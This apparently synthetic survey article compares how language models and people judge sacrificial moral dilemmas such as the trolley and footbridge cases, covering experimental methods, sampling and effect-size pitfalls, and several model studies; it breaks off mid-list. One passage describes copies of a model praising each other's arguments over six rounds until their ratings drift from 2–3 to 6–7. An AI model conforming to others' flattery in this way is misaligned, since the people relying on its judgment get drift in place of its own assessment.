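# How language models judge emotionally vivid moral dilemmas and respond to emotional wording

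## The human pattern and how models are tested against it

A standard tool in moral psychology is the sacrificial dilemma, a short story in which someone can save several lives by ending one. People's verdicts on these stories depend on more than the number of lives saved. They also depend on how the agent does the harm, how vivid the suffering is, and sometimes a mood unrelated to the story. A verdict here means the judgment on a case, whether given as a yes or no, a rating, or a probability of choosing an action. Researchers have since given similar dilemmas to large language models and compared their verdicts with human ones. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. Most of the models studied are older than those in use in late 2026.

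### The trolley and the footbridge

Two cases are central to this research. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you hit a switch that turns it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you stand on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path. His body would stop the trolley, but he would die. Most people would turn the trolley and most would not push the stranger, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five. Psychologists use the term "utilitarian response" for an answer that accepts harm to one person in order to save more. The term comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks acts by the welfare they produce, but a person can give such an answer without holding the theory.

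Philosophers have had trouble justifying the difference. One proposal is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the man on the side track is only in the way. But suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still kill the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley then uses him as a means too, yet most people still approve of it. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) studied what causes these judgments and left their justification to philosophers. They hypothesized that the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this emotion explains why people reject pushing.

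To test this on more than two cases, Greene's group wrote 60 dilemmas, some of them non-moral, and had two coders sort the moral ones. A dilemma counted as personal if the act could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or to members of a particular group, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The rest were impersonal, including the trolley case, in which the agent only redirects an existing threat. Nine participants in each of two experiments judged the proposed acts "appropriate" or "inappropriate" inside a brain scanner. During personal dilemmas, areas that earlier work had linked with emotion were more active, and some areas linked with working memory were less active. Response times also fitted the hypothesis. In personal dilemmas people took longer to approve than to disapprove, as if they had to overcome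 something first, while the other dilemmas showed no significant difference. Because unusual answers might simply be slower, the second experiment included personal dilemmas in which approval was the common answer, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would lead soldiers to a whole group in hiding. Approvals were slow in those dilemmas too.

Many later studies use this sorting to measure the personal-impersonal gap, which is the share of utilitarian responses in impersonal dilemmas minus the share in personal ones. The measure is rough because the two sets differ in much besides directness. The impersonal set of 2001 included keeping the money from a lost wallet, and the personal set included taking one person's organs to save five. Greene's group called the distinction a useful "first cut".

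*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested which features of the footbridge case affect approval. Different groups of people rated versions in which the agent pushes the victim with his hands, pushes him with a pole, stands beside him and opens a trap door with a switch, or operates the same trap door from far away. Neither distance nor touch (hands against pole) made a significant difference. Approval fell when the agent used personal force, meaning that his own muscles generated the force that struck the victim. It was 0.40 standard deviations lower for the pole, which involves personal force, than for the trap door, which does not. The difference was larger, 0.69, in a second set of stories, about an overloaded speedboat. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), people gave 2.28 to pushing a passenger overboard by hand, 2.33 to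 pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he falls off the back.

Greene and colleagues found that personal force mattered only when the harm was intended. They re-sorted ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study by Cushman, Young and Hauser according to whether the agent applied personal force and whether the harm was a means to the rescue or a side effect of it.

| Mean rating (higher = more permissible) | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
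|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Force lowers an act's rating by about two thirds of a point when the harm is a means, but makes no significant difference when the harm is a side effect. This result rests on only nineteen dilemmas, with just three in the lowest-rated cell, but a new experiment with four purpose-built trolley stories found the same interaction. In one of those stories, the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and knocks a man off on the way. People rated this about as acceptable as turning a trolley. They gave clearly lower ratings to pushing the man aside on purpose to get to the same switch.

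The trolley and footbridge cases differ in both force and intention, which complicates comparisons between models and people. A model that accepts one sacrifice and rejects the other could be responding to either difference or to both.

### How far the pattern travels

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries. The effect of personal force appeared in all three cultural clusters (Western, Eastern and Southern). The evidence for its interaction with intention was strong in the Western cluster but inconclusive in the other two, where it depended on which participants the analysis excluded. The interaction was also smaller in the speedboat stories than in the trolley stories in every cluster, and Bago and colleagues could not explain why.

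The absolute percentages are an unreliable yardstick, as the largest data set shows. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to a website what a man beside the tracks should do. Averaged over countries, 81% would have him throw the switch, 72% would have him do so in the loop version, and 51% would have him push the man off the footbridge. All 42 countries showed this order. But the 51% for pushing contradicts the textbook statement that most people refuse to push. The visitors chose to take part, and by the study's estimate a third of them were young, college-educated men, which may explain some of the high figure. Awad and colleagues also cite data showing that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60% among people born after 1990.

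The ordering of people's approval rates is therefore robust, but the rates themselves vary between samples. A model that approves of pushing half the time matches one large human sample and differs sharply from others, so when a study compares models with a percentage from an old paper, the result depends partly on which paper it uses.

### Vivid suffering and unrelated moods

A vivid description adds detail about suffering without changing the available actions or their outcomes. The direction in which it pushes verdicts depends on whose suffering the reader sees.

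In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) gave 71 students 14 dilemmas. Each dilemma had a standard version, a version that made the harmful act more vivid, and a "catastrophe" version that put 20 lives at risk instead of six. No student saw two versions of the same dilemma. In the crying-baby case, the vivid version adds two sentences in which the baby writhes in the agent's arms and fights for breath. On a scale from 0 (a firm no to the sacrifice) to 1 (a firm yes), the mean was 0.45 for standard versions, 0.37 for vivid versions, and 0.54 for catastrophe versions. Forty-six of the 71 students gave lower ratings on the vivid versions than on the standard ones. Students who relied more on intuition than on deliberation gave fewer utilitarian answers, especially in the vivid versions.

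Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested vivid detail on the other side of the choice, where it favours breaking a moral rule. They took dilemmas from MoralChoice, a dataset by Scherrer and colleagues (2023) in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. They used GPT-4o to add vivid descriptions of the suffering that the rule-breaking act would relieve, such as "terrified screams", and reviewed the results by hand. They expected the added feeling to favour the rule-breaking act, citing Doerflinger and Gollwitzer's *Emotion emphasis effects in moral judgment are moderated by mindsets* (2020). As that title indicates, the effect depends on the frame of mind in which people judge. In Sauter and Schirmer's small survey of 132 people, the emotional detail raised the choice of the rule-breaking act by about 10 percentage points, as they had expected.

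The sizes of these two effects can't be compared because the stories and scales differ, but the effects run in opposite directions, and both make sense. Vivid detail counts against the act when it describes harm to the victim, and in the act's favour when it describes distress the act would end. So when a model gives more utilitarian responses after emotional detail is added, we can't tell whether it matches the human pattern without checking whom the detail describes.

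Psychologists call an emotion incidental when it has no connection to the case being judged. Bartels reports a study by Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), who put people into a good mood before showing them the footbridge case and found more utilitarian responses than without it. They proposed that the good mood weakened the bad feeling that normally deters people from pushing. Incidental emotions are a useful probe because any shift they produce must come from something other than the merits of the case. The closest equivalent for a language model is an emotion induction, which adds an emotional state to the prompt and assigns it to the story's narrator, to the judge the model is to play, or to the model itself. Studies vary the emotion's valence (positive or negative) and often the specific emotion. It is hard to tell whether a sentence about sadness affects a model in anything like the way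 a sad film affects a person.

### Three accounts of what emotion does

Greene's dual-process theory holds that automatic emotional responses produce the typical refusals to harm, while slower, controlled reasoning produces the typical utilitarian judgments. Philosophers call the refusals deontological, meaning that they follow duties or prohibitions whatever the result. Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making* reports that he compares the two processes to a camera's fast but inflexible presets and its manual mode. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) argues that the theory does not depend on the 2001 sorting of dilemmas. He was replying to McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie, whose critique, he argued, conflated the theory with that sorting and overlooked more recent evidence.

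Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionism gives reasoning a smaller role. According to Bucciarelli's summary in *Moral dilemmas in females* (2015), a moral judgment enters consciousness as a quick intuition, accompanied by a feeling of good or bad. Arguments come afterwards and serve mostly to justify the judgment and influence other people's intuitions.

According to the affect-as-information theory, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed in the 1980s, people treat their current feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging, moral or not, and they go wrong when the feeling has some other source. This could explain the Valdesolo and DeSteno result, since people cheered up by something unrelated may take their good mood as a sign that pushing is not so bad.

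Psychologists disagree about whether emotion causes the human pattern. According to the moral grammar theories of John Mikhail and Marc Hauser, people judge by unconscious principles, and the emotion follows from the judgment. Researchers can compare language models with people without settling this dispute, because they need only the pattern of human verdicts.

### Getting a verdict from a model

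A person in an experiment can answer by pressing a button, but a model produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a researcher has to turn that text into a verdict. The simplest method is a forced choice, in which the prompt describes the case, lists two actions as A and B, and asks the model to pick one. The alternative is to ask for a rating, often on a scale from 1 to 7 like the one in the speedboat experiment. Ratings can show a small shift in judgment that wouldn't change a yes-or-no answer, but they provide little information if the model gives nearly everything a 4.

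The exact question also matters. In the studies above, people variously answered whether an act was "appropriate", whether it was "morally acceptable", what a bystander should do, and whether they would do it themselves. A person can think an act is acceptable and still be unable to do it. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 published dilemmas partly because earlier research had shown that word count, style of expression and question format influence moral judgments. If a model and a human sample were asked different questions, that alone may explain part of any difference between their answers.

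Models also give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every possible next token and draws one at random, with probability

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. At *T* = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. As *T* approaches 0 the highest-scoring token wins every time. This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose that an added detail moves the probability of "yes" from 45% to 55%. At a temperature near zero, the model seems to swing from never approving to always approving. Suppose instead that the detail moves it from 5% to 45%, which is a far larger change. Near zero, nothing seems to have happened.

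The remedy is to sample repeatedly at a temperature well above zero and report the share of each answer. If the true share is one half, ten samples give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and sixty give about 6. Sauter and Schirmer take sixty samples per case at temperature 1, using three phrasings of the question and both orders of the answers, with ten samples of each combination. They run every case in a fresh session so that one answer cannot influence the next. They then compute the contextual preference shift, which is the probability of the rule-breaking action with the added detail minus its probability without it. A shift of 0.10 means that the model chooses the rule-breaking action 10 percentage points more often with the detail. Sixty samples from one model estimate the tendencies of a single respondent, not of sixty people, so Sauter and Schirmer pool their human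 answers into a single "survey respondent" before comparing them with the model's.

Models sometimes refuse to give a verdict, and the way researchers count these refusals can change the result. Suppose that in 100 samples on the footbridge case, 30 replies approve of pushing, 30 disapprove and 40 decline to answer. A researcher who drops the refusals reports 50% approval, while one who counts them as disapproval reports 30%. If the model declines more often on personal dilemmas than on impersonal ones, the choice between these rules can create or erase a gap between the two kinds of dilemma. Some studies use a second model to guess which option an evasive reply leans towards, which can introduce further errors. Studies should report the refusal rate for each kind of case alongside every result, as well as the model's settings, including whether a reasoning model (one trained to write out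 intermediate steps before it answers) had reasoning switched on.

### Telling a match from noise

If a model's answers change when the harm becomes personal or the suffering vivid, the model may be reproducing the human pattern, diverging from it in a stable way, or giving unstable answers.

To reproduce the human pattern, a model should show a gap in the same direction as the human one, of similar size, and on the same items. A model could match the average human gap but produce it from the wrong dilemmas. A rank correlation between the human and model shifts across items would reveal this, provided that people have answered the same texts as the model. The cases in each pair should also differ in only one feature, as the pole and trap door cases do. The wording of the final question may also produce a gap by itself. In a study that Bucciarelli discusses, 88% of children aged three to five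 said it was right to pull a cord that diverts the danger, and 25% said it was right to push a person. She objects that the children may have ignored the story and answered only the final question, since pulling a cord is harmless in itself and pushing someone is not. A language model could do the same. Researchers can check by giving the model the final question without the story, and by writing new cases, since the famous ones and their usual answers appear often in the text on which models train.

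Stable divergence means that the model differs from people in the same way each time. For example, it might approve of pushing as readily as switching, or the gap between its approval of the two might be twice the human one. To establish this, a study has to show that the difference persists when the dilemma is reworded without changing its meaning, when the order of the answers is reversed, and when the question is asked in another form. It should also rule out the possibility that the model and people disagree about the facts. Greene and colleagues asked their participants how likely the plan was to turn out worse in real life than the story stipulates, and those who thought this more likely rated the act lower. Similarly, a model that rates it unlikely that one man's body can stop a trolley might reject the push for that reason, even if its values are the same as people's.

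In the remaining case, the answers shift with changes that should not matter. If five paraphrases of one dilemma give approval rates anywhere between 20% and 60%, a 10-point shift after an emotional sentence is no evidence of sensitivity to emotion. Paraphrases measure this background variation, but they don't control for the length that vivid descriptions add to the prompt. That requires neutral text of equal length. Bartels's addition to the crying-baby case is 18 words long, and a matching neutral version could read: "The cellar has a low ceiling and a stone floor. Several wooden shelves stand along the far wall." The effect of the vivid content is then the approval rate with the vivid text minus the rate with the neutral text. If the vivid sentences lower approval by 12 points and the neutral sentences lower it by 9, only 3 points can be attributed to the description of suffering. Few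 designs include this comparison. Sauter and Schirmer list the lack of any control for morally irrelevant changes among the limits of their study, and Bartels, who worked with people, compared his vivid texts only with shorter ones.

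## Sets of dilemmas that compare personal with impersonal harm

The personal-impersonal gap is a difference between two averages, so researchers can look for it in a language model by presenting many dilemmas of both kinds. Using many dilemmas keeps one odd case from deciding the result, but the personal and impersonal dilemmas still differ in more than how direct the harm is. Collecting only one answer per dilemma also gives little information about how often the model would repeat that answer.

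### Sixty scenarios and two GPT-3.5 models

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave thirty people and two language models 60 scenarios that Greene and colleagues had used in 2004. Some are non-moral, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The moral ones include the trolley case (impersonal) and the footbridge case (personal). The human participants, most of them in the United Kingdom, said whether each act was appropriate and wrote a short justification. The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2022. Each model answered every scenario thirty times, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its answers would vary somewhat, as people's do.

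People and both models endorsed impersonal acts more often than personal ones. The standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003. Psychologists conventionally count a *d* of 0.8 as large, so 12.11 is extremely large. Both models are now several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of that generation.

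The researchers deleted answers without a clear verdict, such as "it depends". They removed 58 of the 3,600 answers from people and davinci-002, and 180 of the 3,600 from the same people and davinci-003. If they deleted the same human answers both times, at least 122 of the deletions came from davinci-003, or about 7% of its answers. If these deletions were mostly from personal scenarios, the measured gap would describe only the runs in which the model gave a clear verdict.

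### Why the effect size reaches 12

Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the spread around them:

*d* = (mean endorsement of impersonal acts − mean endorsement of personal acts) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation across respondents. The tests treat each of the thirty people as one respondent, and also each of the thirty runs of a model. But people differ from one another in outlook. Some accept many sacrifices and some accept hardly any, which makes *s* large. Thirty runs of one model all come from the same set of probabilities, and only the luck of the draw separates them. If the model endorses scenario *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and there are *n* scenarios of a kind, the variance between runs is

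*s*² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Each term of the sum approaches zero as the model's answers become more consistent, so a perfectly consistent model with any gap would have an infinite *d*.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 20 scenarios of each kind, and that people and two models all endorse about 50% of the impersonal acts and 30% of the personal ones, a gap of about 20 points. If the share of acts endorsed varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 25 points, *d* for people is 0.8. The first model endorses each impersonal act 50% of the time and each personal act 30% of the time, so its share varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 11 points, which gives a *d* of 1.9. The second model gives its usual answer to each scenario 98% of the time, so its standard deviation is about 3 points and its *d* is about 6.

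The published figures are therefore a weaker guide to the size of the gap than they seem. No gap can exceed 100 percentage points, so a *d* of 12.11 means that davinci-003's runs had a standard deviation of at most about 8 points. If davinci-002's runs on 20 scenarios of each kind were independent, their standard deviation could be at most about 11 points, and its gap at most about 25 points. People's shares can vary much more, so their *d* of 0.69 is consistent with a gap of up to about 35 points. Going by the effect sizes alone, davinci-002 could have had a smaller gap than people did. The raw percentages would show which gap was larger, but Garcia and colleagues give them only in a chart, without the numbers.

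The temperature setting also distorts the results. If the verdict depends on a single choice between "yes" and "no", a temperature *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. A model that endorses one act 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at temperature 1 would endorse them about 64% and 36% of the time at 0.7, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 28 even though the model is the same.

Davinci-003 may answer so consistently because of how it was trained. Garcia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives newer models a "correct answer" bias, pushing them towards socially accepted answers and making their answers less varied. Less variation would reduce *s* and so raise *d*, even if the gap did not widen.

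### Two readings of the same data

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reported that the models had "much stronger utilitarian preferences than humans" in personal scenarios. The 2026 version reports that the models were no more utilitarian than the human participants, and that davinci-003 was less utilitarian than they were in personal scenarios. The two versions describe the gap differently but give identical test statistics for it.

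The later description is more credible. The abstract of the 2024 version already reported that both people and models tended to reject the hard utilitarian choices, and that the models were more sensitive to personal framing. These findings are hard to reconcile with a strong utilitarian preference specifically in the personal cases.

The two versions also differ in what they report about the human participants. In 2024 Garcia and colleagues counted a result as significant only if *p* was below 0.001, so they reported no significant gap in people and concluded that the models followed a different moral code. In 2026 they used the usual threshold of 0.05 and reported that people and models showed the same effect. The human data alone are moderate evidence for the gap, since they are about five times as probable if it exists as if it doesn't. But many earlier human samples had also shown the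 gap, so the 2026 reading is more reasonable.

An endorsement in this set is also not always a utilitarian response. One scenario asks whether a driver may leave a man in need of help by the roadside to protect the car's leather upholstery, which would save nobody. Garcia and colleagues did not separate utilitarian answers from others, and they list this as a limitation. They measured a gap in willingness to approve, which overlaps with the gap in utilitarian responses but is not identical to it.

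In the main part of their study, 230 other people read the answers, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed. Readers guessed right 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% of the time with davinci-003. In personal scenarios, they agreed with davinci-003 more than with the human respondents. Garcia and colleagues think that readers may have liked its more deliberate reasoning. Davinci-003 also rejected personal harm more often than the human respondents had, so a simpler possibility is that readers who reject such harm agreed with its verdicts, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and with the justification, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

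Readers also tended to disagree with justifications containing utilitarian words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and in one of the sets they took such words as a sign that an AI had written the text. The models' verdicts, however, were no more utilitarian than people's.

### Models alone and in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six later models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-32B, and two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ. Each model rated how acceptable the decision in a dilemma was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), both alone and in a group of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed the case for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each gave a private final rating.

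Human groups tend to accept more sacrifices than individuals do, and psychologists disagree about why. Keshmirian and colleagues cite one account in which discussion reduces stress and negative emotion, and a newer analysis that attributes the whole effect to greater sensitivity to consequences. If a group of models shifted only when the harm was personal, that would at least resemble what the emotional account predicts.

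The shift did appear only there. For the analysis the researchers fitted a model of the form

log [P(rating > *k*) / P(rating ≤ *k*)] = β*G* − κₖ + terms for the particular dilemma

where *G* is 1 for a group and 0 for a model alone, and κₖ marks the boundary above rating *k*. In personal dilemmas β was 0.594, with a standard error of 0.05. In impersonal dilemmas there was no significant change. Since *e*^0.594 is 1.81, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a model alone had a 30% chance of giving 4 or more, for example, its chance after discussion would be about 44%.

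The next table shows each model's group shift and its starting point, meaning its solo rating of personal dilemmas relative to GPT-4.1, which gave the lowest ratings. Both columns are in logits, the units of β.

| Model | Solo rating of personal dilemmas, relative to GPT-4.1 | Shift from solo to group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0.57 (significant only in groups of three) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.42 | 1.23 |
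| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| QwQ | 2.13 | 0.69 |

The choice of model affects ratings of personal harm at least as much as group discussion does. Working alone, QwQ gave personal harm a mean acceptability rating of 3.56 and GPT-4.1 gave it 2.66, a larger difference than the shift any model made in a group. Both means are on the unacceptable side of the scale's midpoint. Keshmirian and colleagues compare the six models' solo ratings only for personal dilemmas, so their results do not show how any model's solo ratings differed between personal and impersonal harm. If the models initially rated personal harm lower than impersonal harm, the discussion narrowed that gap.

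#### Did emotional language drive the shift?

Keshmirian and colleagues ran automatic text analyses on the models' arguments and concluded that the features that go with utilitarian judgment in people did not explain the models' ratings. Arguments that focused on harm did go with lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.19 for models alone and −0.16 in groups, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The concreteness of the language was almost unrelated to the ratings.

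Their appendix makes the conclusion about emotion less clear-cut. One emotion classifier labelled 39% of the solo arguments as disgust, 37% as neutral and 20% as fear. In the group arguments, disgust fell to 19%, neutral rose to 51% and fear rose slightly to 24%. A second classifier found that approval rose from 12% to 33%. The appendix describes the first classifier's results as a move from negative emotion to neutral that reflects the utilitarian shift. Emotional wording therefore changed along with the ratings, but it is unclear which influenced the other, because a text that defends a higher rating will naturally contain more approval and less disgust. The percentages also cover all the arguments in the study, including those about impersonal harm, where the ratings didn't change. Testing whether the wording itself has any influence would require rewriting the emotional language in a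 discussion, keeping its arguments the same, and seeing whether the final ratings change.

The group condition also ran longer than the solo one. A model working alone wrote one argument and one rating, while the groups went through six rounds and saw everything written before. In a sample discussion from Keshmirian and colleagues, a parent must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. Two copies of a model start with ratings of 2 and 3. In each turn, a copy praises the previous turn and adds a reason for leniency, and the private ratings at the end are 7 and 6. A single model that reread and revised its own argument six times might drift in the same way. The study did not test this, so the shift could come from length or mutual agreement, which need not involve emotion.

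Results from a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes are also consistent with a growing tolerance of direct harm. Five of the six models, all except Qwen3, agreed significantly more with statements that accept harming some people for a greater good when they were in groups. The abstract also mentions greater impartiality as a mechanism in some models, but in the model-by-model results for pairs and triads, impartial concern for everyone's welfare rose significantly in none of them and fell significantly in three.

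### Direct and indirect harm in the same story

The personal and impersonal dilemmas in a large set describe different situations. A tighter comparison offers a direct and an indirect way of doing harm in the same situation. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT (version 4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet twelve scenarios, including several of this type, and compared their answers with those of 1,675 Iranians from four earlier studies. Some of the Iranians had read the scenarios in Persian, their first language, and others in English or Arabic as a second language. Psychologists have often found that people give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, and one explanation is that its words carry less emotional force. Second-language readers are thus a rough human comparison for a respondent with weaker emotions.

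In six of the scenarios, people rated a direct harm, an indirect harm and inaction from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In the ventilator case, for example, the direct option takes a young man off the machine to save five patients. The indirect option connects the five to the machine's second outlet, which lowers his oxygen until he dies. Barabadi and colleagues print the full distribution of human ratings, so the averages can be calculated. The table gives the indirect option's rating minus the direct option's, so a positive number means a preference for indirect harm.

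| Scenario | People, in Persian | People, in English | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Zoo animals (shoot the infected ones or poison the parasites) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Company (shoot an employee or hand him to smugglers) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensive care (take a comatose patient's organs or displace an old woman) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 3 | 3 |
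| Torture (torture a kidnapper or release gas by a button) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car crash (run over an old woman or hit the car ahead) | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

People strongly prefer indirect harm in some stories and show no such preference in others. Both models also prefer indirect harm on average, but their judgments of individual stories don't closely match people's. The clearest cases in which people accepted direct harm more readily than either model are the intensive care and torture stories. The widest disagreement is over intensive care, where ChatGPT rated taking the organs 1 and Sonnet rated it 2, while the human averages were 3.8 in Persian and 4.3 in English.

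The model columns use only one rating per option, so a single unusual answer can change an average considerably. Excluding the car crash dilemma raises Sonnet's average from 0.3 to 1.0. Barabadi and colleagues compared the two models with their successors and found that ChatGPT 5 made the same choice as its predecessor in 82% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 71%, so a new version of the same product can change much of such a table.

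The same limit applies to their footbridge result. Asked for a yes or no, both models declined to push the man. Among people, 37% of those who read the case in Persian would push him, compared with 35% in English and 50% in Arabic. Barabadi and colleagues count this among the cases in which people were more willing than the models to do direct harm. But a model with a 37% chance of answering yes would still answer no most of the time, and two such models would both answer no about 40% of the time.

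The everyday scenarios used by Barabadi and colleagues show a problem with large sets in general. They asked people whether they would keep the money from a lost wallet, lie on a résumé, or have lunch with a judge to gain an advantage in a case. None of these involves bodily harm, so all three are impersonal by Greene's 2001 definition. Among those who read in Persian, 14% would keep the money, 23% would lie and 35% would have the lunch. The average is 24%, compared with the 37% who would push a man to his death. A researcher who calculated a personal-impersonal gap from these three scenarios and the pushing dilemma would get minus 13 points, because keeping the money saves no lives. Barabadi and colleagues nevertheless score each yes as utilitarian. Both models said no to all four, so their gap would be zero.

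With a better choice of impersonal case, the models again prefer impersonal to personal harm. In a version of the trolley problem with three options, 27% of people chose to push the man, 34% to flip the switch and 39% to do nothing. Both models chose to flip the switch.

### The two classic cases on eight models

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) tested the most recent models in this group of studies in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*. They gave each model the lever and footbridge cases and four other dilemmas, asked it to analyse each situation, and pressed it to choose if it avoided a decision.

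| Model | Throw the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro (Perplexity) | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Declined | Declined |

Six of the eight models reversed their answer between the two cases, as most people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to save the greater number in both, and its response included an acknowledgment that it could not reproduce the emotional weight people attach to pushing. So the way the question is put does not automatically produce the reversal. Mistral gave no verdict in either case, even when asked again for one.

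The models' stated reasons were mostly about killing and intention: direct intentional killing for GPT-5, the use of a person as an instrument for Claude, and equivalence to murder for Grok. However, these reasons may not be what produced the verdicts, and the reversal alone isn't enough to tell whether force or intention mattered. Nie and colleagues addressed this difficulty in *MoCa* (2023) by treating personal force as a separate factor. Neuman and colleagues note that models may also respond to such famous cases with well-rehearsed summaries.

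They report one verdict per model and case, and leave repeated prompting to further work. This is weak evidence about any single model. A model that would throw the lever 70% of the time and push 30% of the time, if asked once about each case, would throw the lever but not push in about half of all trials. Those results would be indistinguishable from those of a model that always throws the lever and never pushes.

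### Comparing the gap with the human one

Together, the verdicts from seven of the eight models suggest that models from 2025 separate the two classic cases more sharply than people do. If the seven had the same approval rates as the website visitors in the 42-country study, 81% for the switch and 51% for the push, the chance that all seven would throw the lever and at most one would push would be about 1%. With the 37% push rate of the Iranian respondents who read in Persian, the chance would be about 5%. But this calculation treats the models as independent, and they learned from overlapping text and had similar training, so the true probabilities are higher. Different wording of the two cases might also change the result.

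Like people, davinci-002, davinci-003 and six of the eight models in the study by Neuman and colleagues accept impersonal harm more readily than personal harm. ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same on most of the stories that offer both kinds of harm, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does not on the classic pair of dilemmas. It remains uncertain whether the gap is larger in models than in people. For GPT-3.5, the evidence that it is larger comes from effect sizes, which increase when answers are more consistent. For the later models, the evidence comes from single answers to one pair of dilemmas, or to six stories in which people only sometimes prefer indirect harm.

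## The trolley and footbridge cases under different wordings

Neuman and colleagues asked each model about each case once. Two other studies asked OpenAI models the trolley and footbridge questions hundreds of times, which gives an approval rate for each case and a gap between the two rates in percentage points. One of these studies also changed the wording, and the gap for a single model changed by as much as 92 points.

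### A claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared two models from 2024, GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1-mini, a reasoning model. They sent each question to each model 1,000 times in separate requests. They began the trolley prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and worded the footbridge prompt the same way, but about pushing the person off the bridge. In both prompts, they then asked for a yes or no and for the number of people who would die, to check that the model had understood the case.

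| | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

An evasive reply discusses the dilemma without choosing, while a refusal does not engage with it. The reasoning model answered yes far more often in both cases, which Pfeffer and colleagues call a "utilitarian turn". They ask whether models that are better at logic favor counting lives because rights are harder to put into numbers. They note that they used only one wording and did not test whether the answers were consistent across prompts.

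In their data, whether the reasoning model has the larger personal-impersonal gap depends on how non-answers are counted. If every reply other than "yes" counts as not approving, the gap is 42 points for GPT-4o and 59 for o1-mini. If only clear answers count, GPT-4o approves of pulling the lever 57% of the time and never approves of pushing, a gap of 57 points. o1-mini approves of pulling the lever every time and of pushing 67% of the time, a gap of 33.

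### Four wordings

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study in March 2026 with four models. GPT-4o (the same snapshot as before) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer directly, and o3-mini and o3 are reasoning models from 2025. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then. After running the original prompts 1,000 times each, he ran four wordings of both cases 100 times each:

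- the original wording;
- the original with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No";
- a full description of the case in place of "You know the Trolley Problem";
- "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" in place of "Should I pull the lever?"

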